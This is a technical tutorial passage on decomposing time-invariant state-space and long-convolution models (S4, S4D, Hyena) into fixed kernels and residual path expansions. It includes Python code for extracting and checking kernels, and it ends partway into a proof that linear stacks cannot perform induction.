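# Decomposing time-invariant state-space and long-convolution models into fixed kernels

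## Recurrences, kernels and paths: the background

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in an ordered list of items, such as words, DNA bases or audio samples, and produces an output at every position. It has to mix information across positions, since the output at position 500 may depend on the input at position 20. The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, does this with attention, which computes from each input sequence how much each position should draw on each earlier one. State-space models and long-convolution models are alternatives that researchers have developed mostly since 2021, partly because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length. In many of these models, the mixing weights do not depend on the input. After training, an input 480 steps back has the same weight in every sequence and at every position.

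If a layer's weights are constants, ordinary algebra can turn its output into a sum of terms whose coefficients are known before any input arrives. Decomposing a model means rewriting it in this way, which helps anyone who wants to know what a trained network computes. How far the rewriting can go depends on the model's other parts, and almost every useful model has some that are nonlinear.

### Unrolling a recurrence

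The smallest example keeps a single number as its memory. Let u[t] be the input at step t, x[t] the memory (usually called the state) and y[t] the output, with three learned constants a, b and c:

```
x[t] = a·x[t−1] + b·u[t]
y[t] = c·x[t]
```

Start with an empty state, x[−1] = 0, and substitute. Then x[0] = b·u[0], x[1] = a·b·u[0] + b·u[1], and x[2] = a²·b·u[0] + a·b·u[1] + b·u[2]. Every step multiplies whatever is already in the state by one more factor of a, so an input that arrived some number of steps ago (its lag) has picked up that many factors:

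```
y[t] = sum over lag = 0 … t of  c·a^lag·b·u[t−lag]
```

The state no longer appears, leaving a list of weights, k[lag] = c·a^lag·b, called the kernel, filter or impulse response. The last name comes from signal processing, because the output is the kernel itself when the input is a single 1 followed by zeros. With a = 0.9, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the kernel starts 0.5, 0.45, 0.405, falls to about 0.17 at lag 10 and is below 0.003 by lag 50. With a = −0.9, the weights have the same sizes but alternate in sign. If a is larger than 1 in size, the weights grow with the lag without limit.

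In practice, layers have a state of N numbers, and a, b and c become matrices A, B and C. The derivation is the same except that the order of multiplication now matters, and the kernel is k[lag] = C·A^lag·B. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021), which introduced the S4 model, unrolls the recurrence this way to get CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. Many papers add a term D·u[t] to the output, which only changes k[0]. The S4 paper omits it because it amounts to a skip connection. If A is diagonal, the layer is N scalar recurrences in parallel, and its kernel is the sum of their N kernels. The diagonal entries may be complex numbers, in which case a component oscillates as it decays.

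Indexing conventions differ, which can cause mistakes when comparing formulas. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger, 2024), an overview for control theorists, uses the update x[t+1] = A·x[t] + B·u[t]. Under this convention the kernel is delayed by one step, and the current input affects the output only through D.

### One layer in three forms

The recurrence suits generating a sequence one item at a time, because the computation per step does not grow with the length of the past. In training, the whole sequence is available, so S4 instead computes the convolution kernel and uses a fast Fourier transform to apply it to all positions at once. Both forms give the same outputs.

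The third form is a matrix. Stack the inputs in a column, and for four positions the layer is

```
y[0]     k[0]   0     0     0       u[0]
y[1]  =  k[1]  k[0]   0     0    ·  u[1]
y[2]     k[2]  k[1]  k[0]   0       u[2]
y[3]     k[3]  k[2]  k[1]  k[0]     u[3]
```

The entry in row t, column s is k[t−s]. Entries above the diagonal are zero, so no output depends on later inputs. Each diagonal repeats a single value, which makes the matrix Toeplitz. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, write out the same matrix for the convolutions in their DNA models.

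For a sequence of 16,384 steps, the length of one well-known benchmark task, the matrix has about 134 million nonzero entries, but because of this repetition only 16,384 of them are distinct. A diagonal layer with a state size of 64 produces these distinct values from 128 complex numbers. An attention head also multiplies the sequence by a lower-triangular matrix, so the two kinds of layer are directly comparable, but the head's matrix has no such repetition and changes with every input.

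The example has one number at each position, but networks have a vector of many channels. S4 gives each channel its own state-space model, then mixes the channels with a matrix applied at each position. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) instead feeds all channels into one shared state, so each k[lag] is a matrix from input channels to output channels. The full convolution matrix is still Toeplitz, but with these matrices as blocks in place of single numbers.

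### Linearity and time invariance

Engineers call such a layer linear time-invariant, or LTI. A layer can have either property without the other. A layer T is linear if it obeys superposition, meaning that T(αu + βv) = α·T(u) + β·T(v) for any inputs u and v and any constants α and β. It is time-invariant if delaying the input, with zeros in front, delays the output by the same number of steps and changes nothing else. A matrix can describe any linear layer, and if the layer is also time-invariant, each diagonal of that matrix is constant.

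The S5 model of Smith and colleagues can be linear without being time-invariant. It can process measurements taken at irregular intervals by using a different matrix A at each step, according to the time elapsed. For a given set of intervals, superposition still holds, but the weight from step 3 to step 5 need not equal the weight from step 10 to step 12. In the scalar case, the weight from step 3 to step 5 is c·a[5]·a[4]·b instead of c·a²·b. The layer is still a lower-triangular matrix, but generally no longer a convolution.

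Many common systems are time-invariant but not linear. Squaring every input is time-invariant, but doubling the input quadruples the output. The classical recurrent network, x[t] = σ(A·x[t−1] + B·u[t]) with a squashing function σ such as tanh, is also time-invariant if it starts from an empty state. So is a layer that multiplies the outputs of two fixed convolutions, which is called gating.

Mamba, a 2023 model, computes some of its recurrence parameters from the current input. Amo Alonso and colleagues class it as linear time-varying, which is right if one takes the sequence of matrices as given. The whole map from input to output is nonlinear, because doubling the input changes the matrices and so breaks superposition. It is also time-invariant, because delaying the input only delays the output. Calling this map linear time-varying would wrongly imply that one fixed matrix takes every input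 to its output.

### The residual stream and path expansion

Whether a deep network breaks up into readable terms depends on how its layers connect. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked this out for transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes its input from a running vector at each position, which they call the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding (the vector that stands for the input token) plus the sum of all layer outputs so far.

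Adding instead of overwriting means that a layer F acts on the stream as 1 + F, where 1 stands for passing the stream through unchanged. If two layers F₁ and F₂ are linear, the product multiplies out:

```
(1 + F₂)(1 + F₁) = 1 + F₁ + F₂ + F₂F₁
```

Every term on the right is a path from input to output. The 1 is the path that skips both layers, F₁ and F₂ are the paths through one layer each, and F₂F₁ is the path through both. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path, so an analyst can study each term separately.

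Attention is not linear, because the network computes the attention pattern (the matrix that mixes positions) from the input. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by splitting each head into its pattern and a fixed matrix that acts on the vector at each position, then freezing the pattern. In their thought experiment, the model runs once to record all the patterns, then again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens, so the expansion is valid. They also left out the normalisation steps and the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

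In a model with one attention layer, the direct path can only encode which token tends to follow which. Each head contributes patterns over three tokens. For example, "in" with "keep" some way before it raises the score of "mind". The expansion also revealed a defect, which is that a single head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay". This happens because one factor of the head's weights determines where it attends, and a separate factor determines how the attended token changes the output scores.

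With two layers the expansion gains terms in which one head acts on another's output. To measure how much these terms contribute, the team reran the model several times with frozen attention patterns. In the first run they replaced every head's output with zeros, which left only the direct path, and saved what the heads would have written. In the next run they wrote those saved outputs into the stream, which allowed paths through one head, and each later run allowed paths one head longer. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much paths of that length contribute. In their small two-layer model, paths through two heads mattered little. The interesting behaviour came from first-layer heads changing the attention patterns of second-layer heads, which produced "induction heads" that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Freezing the patterns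 leaves out this effect, so the team also had to expand the attention scores to recover it.

Replacing the attention pattern with a Toeplitz matrix makes the mixing matrix a constant of the model, so there is no pattern to record or freeze. The expansion of a linear stack then holds for every input, whereas the expansion of a frozen transformer holds only for the text that produced its attention patterns. However, a linear stack of fixed kernels cannot implement an induction head, which must look back a distance that depends on the text. Models of this family have to get that kind of behaviour from the nonlinearities and gates around their kernels, or from attention layers mixed in with them.

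An exact expansion can still be too large to understand. Elhage and colleagues point out that with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's expanded token-to-token matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, and they compare understanding their one-layer model to understanding the weights of a giant linear regression. Fixed kernels reduce the positional part of the problem to a list of numbers but don't shrink the vocabulary part.

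### The family, and where it is in use

S4 (2021) set the pattern for later models. It initialised A with the HiPPO matrix, chosen on theoretical grounds because it lets the state retain a compressed history of the input, and was the first model to beat random guessing on Path-X, the 16,384-step task mentioned above. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced S4D, which makes A diagonal and performs comparably to S4 in almost all settings. S5 replaced the bank of single-channel models with one shared state, and the convolution with a parallel way of running the recurrence. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) instead started with a classical recurrent network and altered it until it matched S4, which produced the Linear Recurrent Unit. Deleting the tanh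 from the recurrence was enough to raise accuracy on ListOps, a task of nested list operations, from 43.9% to 50.4%. H3 wraps S4 in gates meant to mimic the operations of a transformer, and Hyena (2023) keeps the gates but lets the long kernel be any learned filter. Mamba differs from all of these models because its recurrence depends on the input.

Time-invariant models still outperform Mamba on at least one benchmark. On the Long Range Arena, a set of long-sequence tasks that includes Path-X, Amo Alonso and colleagues list averages between 85.7% and 87.5% for S4, S4D, S5 and the Linear Recurrent Unit, against 66.6% for Mamba's recurrence. The comparison favors the older models, because their figures are the best their developers reported, while Amo Alonso and colleagues trained Mamba's recurrence themselves. Even so, a gap of about 20 points is wide, and they had no explanation for it.

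Fixed kernels are currently used in DNA modelling. The Evo 2 models, the largest of which has 40 billion parameters, use the StripedHyena 2 architecture. Ku and colleagues describe its three kinds of convolution, which use very short filters of 4 to 7 steps in the final large runs, medium filters of around 128 steps, and long filters that span the whole sequence. The long filters are sums of many real exponentials, each of the scalar form described above. In a test at 7 billion parameters, the mixed layout reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 2.83 on DNA, against 3.09 for attention alone.

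Ku and colleagues call these layers "input-dependent convolutions", a term that can mislead because the filters are learned constants. The dependence on the input comes entirely from multiplying filtered signals together. Only the attention layers, five of them in the 7-billion-parameter models, cannot be analyzed with fixed kernels.

Work on this design continued through 2026. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) compares 1-billion-parameter Evo 2-style hybrids with pure transformers trained on the same DNA data; the transformers diverged until the researchers cut their learning rate tenfold. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) compares a StripedHyena 2 model and the earlier HyenaDNA with Caduceus, which is built on Mamba, so the field is using both kinds of recurrence. The Linear Recurrent Unit also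 has an input-dependent descendant, the RG-LRU.

In early tests, S4 also reached 98.3% accuracy on raw speech clips of 16,000 samples and had lower errors than a specialised transformer in 40 of 50 forecasting settings. Researchers still study the theory of S4 and S4D. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) examines how such models learn, and *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) examines how the starting values of A shape them.

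## Isolating the time-invariant part and extracting its kernel

The first steps in analysing a trained S4, S4D or Hyena model are to find where the fixed kernels begin and end, extract them, and check that they reproduce what the model computes.

### Sorting the parts of a block

In the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues place nonlinear activations between layers, so the SSMs and the channel-mixing matrix W that follows them are both linear. Later versions have more nonlinear parts. In the S4D paper, Gu and colleagues replaced W with a gated linear unit (GLU) for their Long Range Arena runs. The GLU computes (W₁y) ∘ σ(W₂y), where σ maps each number to between 0 and 1 and ∘ multiplies elementwise. The copy of the S4 layer in POPGym, a reinforcement-learning benchmark, has two nonlinearities by default, a GLU and a GELU. The GELU is the smooth function x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

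*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hyena operator of order N. A linear map produces N+1 projections of the input, and a short convolution runs over each channel of each projection. The operator then convolves one projection with a long filter, multiplies the result by the next projection, and repeats until it has used them all.

| Part | Found in | Linear? | Time-invariant? |
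|---|---|---|---|
| SSM or long convolution | all | yes | yes |
| Short convolution | Hyena | yes | yes |
| Channel-mixing matrix, input projections | all | yes, or affine if it has a bias | yes |
| Batch normalisation at inference | S4, S4D | affine | yes |
| GELU, GLU | S4, S4D | no | yes |
| Multiplication by a projection (gate) | Hyena | no | yes |
| Layer normalisation | some S4 and S4D models | no | yes |
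| Dropout or batch normalisation in training mode | S4, S4D | no | no |

The mixing matrix is a convolution whose kernel is zero except at lag 0. It merges with the SSMs into one kernel per pair of channels, W[i,j]·k_j[lag], unless a nonlinearity such as a GELU separates them.

At inference, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation. These are constants, so the operation is affine (a linear map plus an offset). Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation from the current vector, so it is not affine, and doubling the input leaves the output almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues used batch normalisation for most Long Range Arena tasks but layer normalisation for the image task. The choice seems to matter little for accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images read pixel by pixel, S4 scored 91.12%, and 90.46% after Gu and colleagues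 swapped the normalisation. Someone training a model to analyse it could therefore use batch normalisation with little loss of accuracy.

Dropout randomly zeroes parts of the signal, but only during training. In *s4.py*, a standalone implementation of S4, each training-mode call draws a new random mask, so two runs on the same input give different outputs. Any test of linearity will fail unless the model is in inference mode.

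### The kernel from the parameters

S4D stores its modes in continuous time. Mode n has a complex number a_n, an input weight B_n and an output weight C_n, and follows the differential equation x′(t) = a_n·x(t) + B_n·u(t). The step size Δ turns this into a recurrence. Zero-order hold, one rule for doing so, treats the input as constant during each interval of length Δ. Over one interval the old state is multiplied by exp(Δ·a_n), and the constant input contributes the integral of exp(a_n·s) from 0 to Δ, which gives

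```
λ_n = exp(Δ·a_n)
B̄_n = (exp(Δ·a_n) − 1) / a_n · B_n
```

C_n does not change. The bilinear rule replaces the exponential with a ratio:

```
λ_n = (1 + Δ·a_n/2) / (1 − Δ·a_n/2)
B̄_n = Δ·B_n / (1 − Δ·a_n/2)
```

Models trained with either rule perform about equally well, but their trained weights are not interchangeable. On Path-X, small S4D models reached 92.12% with the bilinear rule and 92.09% with zero-order hold. One standard initialisation sets a_n = −1/2 + iπn. With Δ = 0.1, the angle of λ_1 is 0.314 radians per step under zero-order hold and 0.312 under the bilinear rule, but for λ_9 the angles are 2.83 and 1.91. Applying the wrong rule leaves the slow modes nearly right and badly misplaces the fast ones. The rule has to be read from the model's configuration, because the same model name can refer to either. Amo Alonso and colleagues describe S4D with zero-order hold, while the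 base version in the S4D paper uses the bilinear rule.

With λ_n and B̄_n in hand, the kernel is

```
K[l] = Re( sum over n of  C_n · B̄_n · λ_n^l )
```

where the size of λ_n sets how fast a mode decays and its angle how fast it oscillates.

Complex modes of a real-valued system come in conjugate pairs, and the two terms of a pair add up to twice the real part of either one. Implementations therefore usually store one mode from each pair, N/2 modes for a state size of N, and return twice the real part of the sum. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* omits the factor of 2 from its formula. Either convention works in training, because C can absorb the factor, but a trained C gives the right kernel only under the convention it was trained with. Implementations also differ in which half they store. *s4.py* keeps the modes with negative imaginary parts, while the NumPy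 listing in the S4D paper keeps the positive ones. Conjugating λ to switch between them changes the kernel unless B and C are conjugated too.

The same listing stores the logarithms of Δ and −Re(a_n), the second of which keeps every real part negative. Before using the formulas, an analyst has to exponentiate both and negate the second result to recover Re(a_n). The line that initialises C mistakenly draws different numbers of real and imaginary parts; there should be N/2 of each.

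The original S4 takes more work because its A is a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank term, so the diagonal entries alone do not give the modes. In the S4D paper, Gu and colleagues proved that dropping the low-rank term from the standard HiPPO matrix and halving B leaves the basis kernels unchanged in the limit of infinite state size. The proof does not cover matrices altered by training, and dropping the term from the S4-FouT variant changes the kernels drastically. The safe method is to discretise the full matrix and compute C·Ā^l·B̄ directly.

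S4 also computes its kernel through a Fourier transform of fixed length L. Sampling the transform of an infinite kernel at L points would add the later lags onto the earlier ones, so S4 first cancels them by multiplying C by (I − A^L), where A is the discrete matrix. lrnnx, a library that includes a port of the S4 code, has a function that recomputes this modified C for twice the length. Using the modified C as if it were the original gives K[l] − K[l+L] instead of K[l]. The result is nearly correct if the kernel has decayed to near zero by lag L, but too small for slowly decaying modes.

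A Hyena filter has no modes to sum. Poli and colleagues define it as

```
h[t] = Window(t) · FFN(PositionalEncoding(t))
```

where FFN is a small feed-forward network with sine activations. Extraction means running this network on positions 0 to L−1 and multiplying by the window. No input sequence is involved. Fu and Arora (2023), in *hyena utils*, a version of the Hyena filter code, encode position as a number from 0 to 1 over the trained length, along with a sine and cosine. Their position table is itself trainable, so extraction should use the stored table and not a fresh one. The window is exp(−t·|δ|) plus an optional constant, with a different δ for each channel. With the default settings, the fastest-decaying channel's window falls to 1% after 30% of the trained length, while the slowest is still at about 5% at the end. The code also has a "bias" that multiplies the current input and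 adds the result to the output. This belongs in the kernel at lag 0, although the function that computes the filter does not return it.

### The kernel from outside, and the checks

The other way to obtain the kernel is to feed the isolated layer an impulse (a 1 followed by zeros) and record the output. This works however the model stores its parameters. Subtracting the layer's response to an all-zero input removes any offset. When each channel has its own SSM, a single run with an impulse in every channel gives all of the layer's kernels. The standard Long Range Arena S4D model has 6 layers of 256 such channels, or 1,536 in total. A layer with a shared state, such as S5, needs a separate run for each input channel.

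The following code computes an S4D kernel and runs four checks for one channel:

```python
import numpy as np

def s4d_kernel(a, B, C, dt, L, rule, half_stored):
    if rule == "zoh":
        lam = np.exp(dt * a)
        Bd = (lam - 1) / a * B
    else:                                  # bilinear
        lam = (1 + dt*a/2) / (1 - dt*a/2)
        Bd = dt * B / (1 - dt*a/2)
    powers = lam[:, None] ** np.arange(L)  # one row per mode
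    k = ((C * Bd) @ powers).real
    return 2*k if half_stored else k

def gap(x, y):
    return np.abs(x - y).max() / np.abs(y).max()

def check(layer, recur, k, s, tol=1e-10):
    L = len(k)
    f = lambda u: layer(u) - layer(np.zeros(L))
    delay = lambda w: np.concatenate([np.zeros(s), w[:L-s]])
    u, v = np.random.randn(2, L)
    impulse = np.eye(L)[0]
    return {
        "superposition": gap(f(2*u - 3*v), 2*f(u) - 3*f(v)) < tol,
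        "shift":         gap(f(delay(u)), delay(f(u))) < tol,
        "recurrence":    gap(recur(u), f(u)) < tol,
        "kernel":        gap(f(impulse), k) < tol,
    }
```

`layer` is the model's convolution, cut off before the first nonlinearity. `recur` is the same convolution in step-by-step mode, started from an empty state. The lrnnx documentation page *s4 kernel* shows calls for both modes. If the layer has a D term, D has to be added to k[0] first.

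A relative error of 10⁻¹⁰ is a sensible pass threshold in double precision. In single precision, 10⁻⁴ is more realistic, because rounding errors build up over long Fourier transforms and thousands of recurrent steps. Rerunning a borderline result in double precision will shrink rounding error by several orders of magnitude but leave the error from a real nonlinearity the same.

The superposition and shift tests show that the layer is LTI, but not that the extracted kernel is correct. Any fixed convolution passes both, so they don't detect a missing factor of 2 or the wrong discretisation rule. The recurrence check can also miss these errors if the analyst writes both the recurrence and the kernel using the same wrong λ. Comparing the computed kernel with the impulse response of the model's own code catches them.

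The recurrence check catches indexing mistakes. In their background section, Poli and colleagues give an SSM that updates as x[t+1] = A·x[t] + B·u[t] but state its kernel as C·A^t·B, which is the kernel for x[t] = A·x[t-1] + B·u[t]. Coded as printed, the recurrence and the kernel give outputs that are one step apart.

### Common errors and their symptoms

Omitting the conjugate pairs gives a kernel with the right shape but exactly half the amplitude. If the real part isn't taken, the kernel is complex, and plotting its magnitude hides the mistake because a single oscillating mode then looks like smooth decay.

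The S4D formula returns a number for any lag, but training on sequences of length L does not test the kernel beyond L. DSS, a diagonal model that preceded S4D, left the real part of a_n unconstrained, so a mode can grow. If |λ| is 1.001, the mode grows 2.7-fold over 1,000 steps, which may not disrupt training, and about 22,000-fold over 10,000 steps. DSS also normalises each mode by its sum over L steps, so computing the kernel at a different length rescales all of it. In Fu and Arora's Hyena code, the position table ends at the trained length and the convolution routine fills the rest with zeros, so the kernel stops abruptly without an error message. Rebuilding the filter with a longer table stretches it instead of extending it, because position still runs from 0 to 1.

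Convolution by fast Fourier transform is circular unless the input and kernel are padded with zeros to at least 2L−1 steps. Without padding, late inputs affect early outputs. For example, with the kernel 0.5·0.9^lag and L = 8, an impulse at the last position should produce an output of 0 at position 0, but the circular version gives 0.45, the weight for lag 1. An impulse at position 0 never reveals this error, because nothing wraps around, but the shift check does.

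Bidirectional models also use later inputs. For all of their Long Range Arena tasks, Gu and colleagues used a version of S4D that joins two kernels back to back, one for each direction. An impulse at position 0 reveals only the forward kernel, so the impulse should go in the middle of the sequence. Reading the joined array as a single causal kernel produces a spurious bump at the largest lags, which is the start of the backward kernel. The shift check as coded above will fail because it requires zero output before the input arrives. *hyena utils* contains two ways of joining the kernels, one that puts the first backward weight at lag 0 and one that puts it at lag −1.

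The easiest mistake is to send the impulse through the whole block. In an S4 block with a GELU after the SSM, the output is then GELU(k[lag]). For the kernel 0.5, −0.45, 0.405, the recorded values are about 0.35, −0.15 and 0.27, so negative weights look much weaker than they are. A very small impulse instead gives half the true kernel, because the GELU has slope 1/2 at zero. The distortion is worse in a Hyena block, because the gates, which are the projections that multiply the filtered signal, are nonzero only where the short convolution has spread the impulse. With a short filter of 3 steps and no bias terms, the output is exactly zero from position 3 onwards, even if the long filter spans thousands of steps.

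## Expanding a linear stack into paths

After checking each layer's kernel, an analyst can combine the kernels into a description of the whole model. The combination is exact only if every part between input and output is linear, so this section considers a stack of L layers without GELUs, gates or layer normalisation. Each layer convolves every channel with that channel's kernel, mixes the channels with a matrix W, and adds the result to the residual stream. Analyses of practical models start from this linear stack, which is simple enough that one can prove what it cannot do.

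### From a product to a sum

The two-layer path expansion extends to any depth. The whole stack applies (1 + F_L)…(1 + F₁) to its input, and taking either the 1 or the F from each bracket gives 2^L terms. For three layers:

```
(1 + F₃)(1 + F₂)(1 + F₁)
   = 1 + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + F₂F₁ + F₃F₁ + F₃F₂ + F₃F₂F₁
```

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) writes out the same sum for linear residual networks in general, with one path for each subset of the layers. The number of paths of each length follows the binomial coefficients, as *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) points out. Six layers give 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1 paths of lengths 0 to 6, or 64 in total. Deleting a layer removes the half of the paths that run through it. Early state-space models had few enough paths to list in full. *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear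 State-Space Layers* (2021), a forerunner of S4, mainly used stacks of six and four layers, which give 64 and 16 paths, although its layer normalisation would have to be removed for the expansion to hold.

The idea of counting paths comes from image recognition, where *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) introduced it as the "unraveled view". Image networks have nonlinear layers, so their output is not the sum of what the separate paths would produce, and the evidence for the view was experimental. Deleting or reordering layers reduced performance only modestly and smoothly, and short paths supplied most of the gradient during training. *On residual network depth* (2025) reviews later attempts to give the view a firmer mathematical basis. In a linear stack, the output equals the sum of the path outputs by algebra, so the view needs no experimental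 support.

To use the sum, one needs the kernel of a path such as F₂F₁. Layer 1 produces z[s], the sum over i of k₁[i]·u[s−i], and layer 2 produces y[t], the sum over j of k₂[j]·z[t−j]. After substitution, an input n steps back reaches the output once for every pair i and j that add up to n:

```
(k₂ * k₁)[n] = sum over m = 0 … n of  k₂[n−m]·k₁[m]
```

The path is therefore also a convolution, and its kernel is the convolution of the two layers' kernels. The direct path has the kernel 1, 0, 0 and so on. For longer paths, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Effect of Depth on the Expressivity of Deep Linear State-Space Models* that the kernel at lag t is a sum over all the ways of dividing t steps among the layers. Their stacks have no residual connections, so the formula describes the single path through every layer. With six layers, there are 96,560,646 ways to divide a lag of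 100. Convolving the kernels two at a time gives the same sum without listing every division.

### Two layers and one channel

Let layer 1 have the kernel 0.9^n and layer 2 the kernel 0.5^n. The model has four paths:

| Lag | Direct | Layer 1 only | Layer 2 only | Both layers | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.51 | 2.57 |
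| 3 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 1.484 | 2.338 |

At lag 2, for example, the path through both layers has the weight 1·0.81 + 0.5·0.9 + 0.25·1 = 1.51. This is the path's largest weight, even though each layer gives the most weight to the current input. A longer lag can be divided between the layers in more ways, and at first the number of ways rises faster than the individual weights fall.

Summing the geometric series gives a closed form for this path, an identity that Bao and colleagues also use:

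```
(0.9^(n+1) − 0.5^(n+1)) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 2.25·0.9^n − 1.25·0.5^n
```

The path contains the same two modes as the layers, with new residues. Adding the other paths gives the whole model's kernel, 3.25·0.9^n − 0.25·0.5^n, plus 1 at lag 0 for the direct path. The fast mode's residue is +1 in layer 2 but −0.25 in the full model. Someone looking only at layer 2 would conclude that this mode increases the influence of recent inputs, but in the full model it slightly reduces that influence.

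In a single-channel stack, a layer with kernel μ^n multiplies the residue of another layer's mode λ by 1 + 1/(1 − μ/λ). Bao and colleagues' general formula has the same fractions without the added 1, which comes from the residual connection. The fraction becomes very large when μ and λ are close. For kernels 0.9^n and 0.89^n, the two-layer path is 90·0.9^n − 89·0.89^n, which is only 1 at lag 0 because the two large terms nearly cancel. Large residues in a deep stack can therefore be an artefact of nearly equal modes. If both kernels are 0.9^n, the path's kernel is (n+1)·0.9^n, which peaks at about 3.87 at lags 8 and 9.

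Stacking linear layers creates no new modes. Bao and colleagues prove that one layer with a state size of l·m can reproduce l layers with a state size of m each. With diagonal matrices, this requires that no two layers share an eigenvalue. For example, two layers that share the eigenvalue 0.9 can produce the kernel (n+1)·0.9^n, which is not a sum of two pure exponentials. In the other direction, l layers of size m can reproduce any single layer of size l(m−1)+1, but not every layer that is one mode larger. Depth does allow smaller weights. If the B and C entries of a single layer go up to 1,000, five layers with about the same number of parameters can produce the same kernel with no entry above 20. The kernels of the individual layers need not resemble the kernel of the whole stack.

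Models with the same total kernel therefore behave identically but can have different paths, depending on how training divided the computation among the layers. For example, a one-layer residual model with the kernel 3.25·0.9^n − 0.25·0.5^n gives the same output as the two-layer example for every input, but has two paths instead of four.

### Many channels

With H channels, a layer's weight at each lag is a matrix. For an S4-style layer it is the mixing matrix times a diagonal matrix of the channels' kernel values, M[n] = W·diag(k₁[n], …, k_H[n]). *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models* compares this arrangement to depthwise-separable convolution, a design in which every channel has its own filter and a separate step mixes the channels at each position. In the S5 layer of Smith and colleagues, M[n] is simply C·A^n·B. Either way, the path through two layers is

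```
P[n] = sum over m = 0 … n of  M₂[n−m]·M₁[m]
```

For S4-style layers, the weight from input channel j to output channel i is

```
P[n][i,j] = sum over c of  W₂[i,c]·W₁[c,j]·(k₂,c * k₁,j)[n]
```

Here k₁,j is the kernel of channel j in layer 1, and c indexes the channels through which the signal can pass between layers. With 256 channels, every entry is a weighted sum of 256 composed kernels.

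The order of the layers now matters, because matrices generally do not commute. With a single channel, the kernels are scalar-valued and their convolutions commute, so swapping two layers changes nothing. Suppose layer 1 copies channel 1 into channel 2, and layer 2 copies channel 2 into channel 3. The path through both carries a signal from channel 1 to channel 3. If we swap the layers, the copy into channel 3 happens before anything from channel 1 has reached channel 2, so the path's kernel is zero.

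The following code computes the kernel of every path in a stack, with each layer given as an array of matrices, one per lag:

```python
import numpy as np

def compose(later, earlier):            # shape: (lags, out, in)
    out = np.zeros_like(earlier)
    for n in range(len(earlier)):
        for m in range(n + 1):
            out[n] += later[n - m] @ earlier[m]
    return out

def path_kernels(layers):               # layers[0] acts first
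    lags, H, _ = layers[0].shape
    direct = np.zeros((lags, H, H))
    direct[0] = np.eye(H)
    paths = {(): direct}
    for i, M in enumerate(layers):
        paths.update({S + (i,): compose(M, k) for S, k in paths.items()})
    return paths
```

The sum of all the path kernels should equal the impulse response of the whole linear stack, which can be measured with one run per input channel. A mismatch usually means the layers are in the wrong order or W multiplies on the wrong side. Neither mistake shows up in a one-channel test. At 256 channels and 1,024 lags, a single path's kernel has 67 million entries, so it is better to store the layers and compute path kernels as needed.

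### One table per lag

A language model starts and ends with tokens. An embedding matrix E turns each input token into a vector of channels, and an unembedding matrix U turns the final stream into one score for each token that might come next. Let G[n] be the sum of all path kernels at lag n. Then

```
T[n] = U·G[n]·E
```

is a table with a row for every possible next token and a column for every possible earlier token. To score a candidate next token, the model looks up one entry for each token in the text so far, in the table for that token's lag, and adds the entries together. The entries do not depend on one another. "Keep" one step back adds the same amount to the score of "mind" whether the current word is "in" or "at". The scores are logarithms of odds up to a constant, so each past token multiplies the odds of "mind" against any other word by a fixed factor.

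The direct path contributes only to T[0], where it adds the table U·E. Elhage and colleagues note that in transformers this table often seems to hold the word pairs that general grammar does not cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". In a linear stack of fixed kernels, every other path also contributes to T[0], because each layer has a weight at lag 0. G[0] is the product of the matrices (1 + M[0]) for all layers, so the one-channel example starts at 2·2 = 4.

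An attention head with a frozen pattern also adds one term per past token, but it applies the same token-to-token table to every earlier token, scaled by a single attention weight, whereas a state-space layer can apply a different table at each lag. *How Many Heads Make an SSM?* (Ghodsi, 2025) shows that if the matrices M[0], M[1], M[2] and so on span a space of k dimensions, reproducing the layer takes exactly k attention-style heads, each with one shared matrix. For example, a two-channel state that rotates by 90 degrees at each step has the identity, the rotation and their negatives as its matrices, so two heads can reproduce it, but one cannot approximate it closely. By the same count, an S4-style layer with 256 linearly independent kernels and an invertible W would need 256 heads. If the attention pattern may depend on the text, attention has the advantage instead.

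With a vocabulary of 50,000, the tables for 1,024 lags would have about 2.6 trillion entries. Each table's rank is at most the number of channels, so an analyst can store E, U and the matrices G[n] and compute entries on demand. For DNA, which has four bases, each table has only 16 entries. The tables for a linear stack that reads 16,384 steps back would have 262,144 entries in total, which one could plot as 16 curves. This would work only for a purely linear model, and the DNA models now in use have gates.

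### Why a linear stack cannot do induction

Four short texts are enough to prove that a linear stack cannot copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They use the tokens A, B, 1 and 2, with the correct next token on the right:

```
A 1 B 2 A  →  1
A 1 B 2 B  →  2
A 2 B 1 A  →  2
A 2 B 1 B  →  1
```

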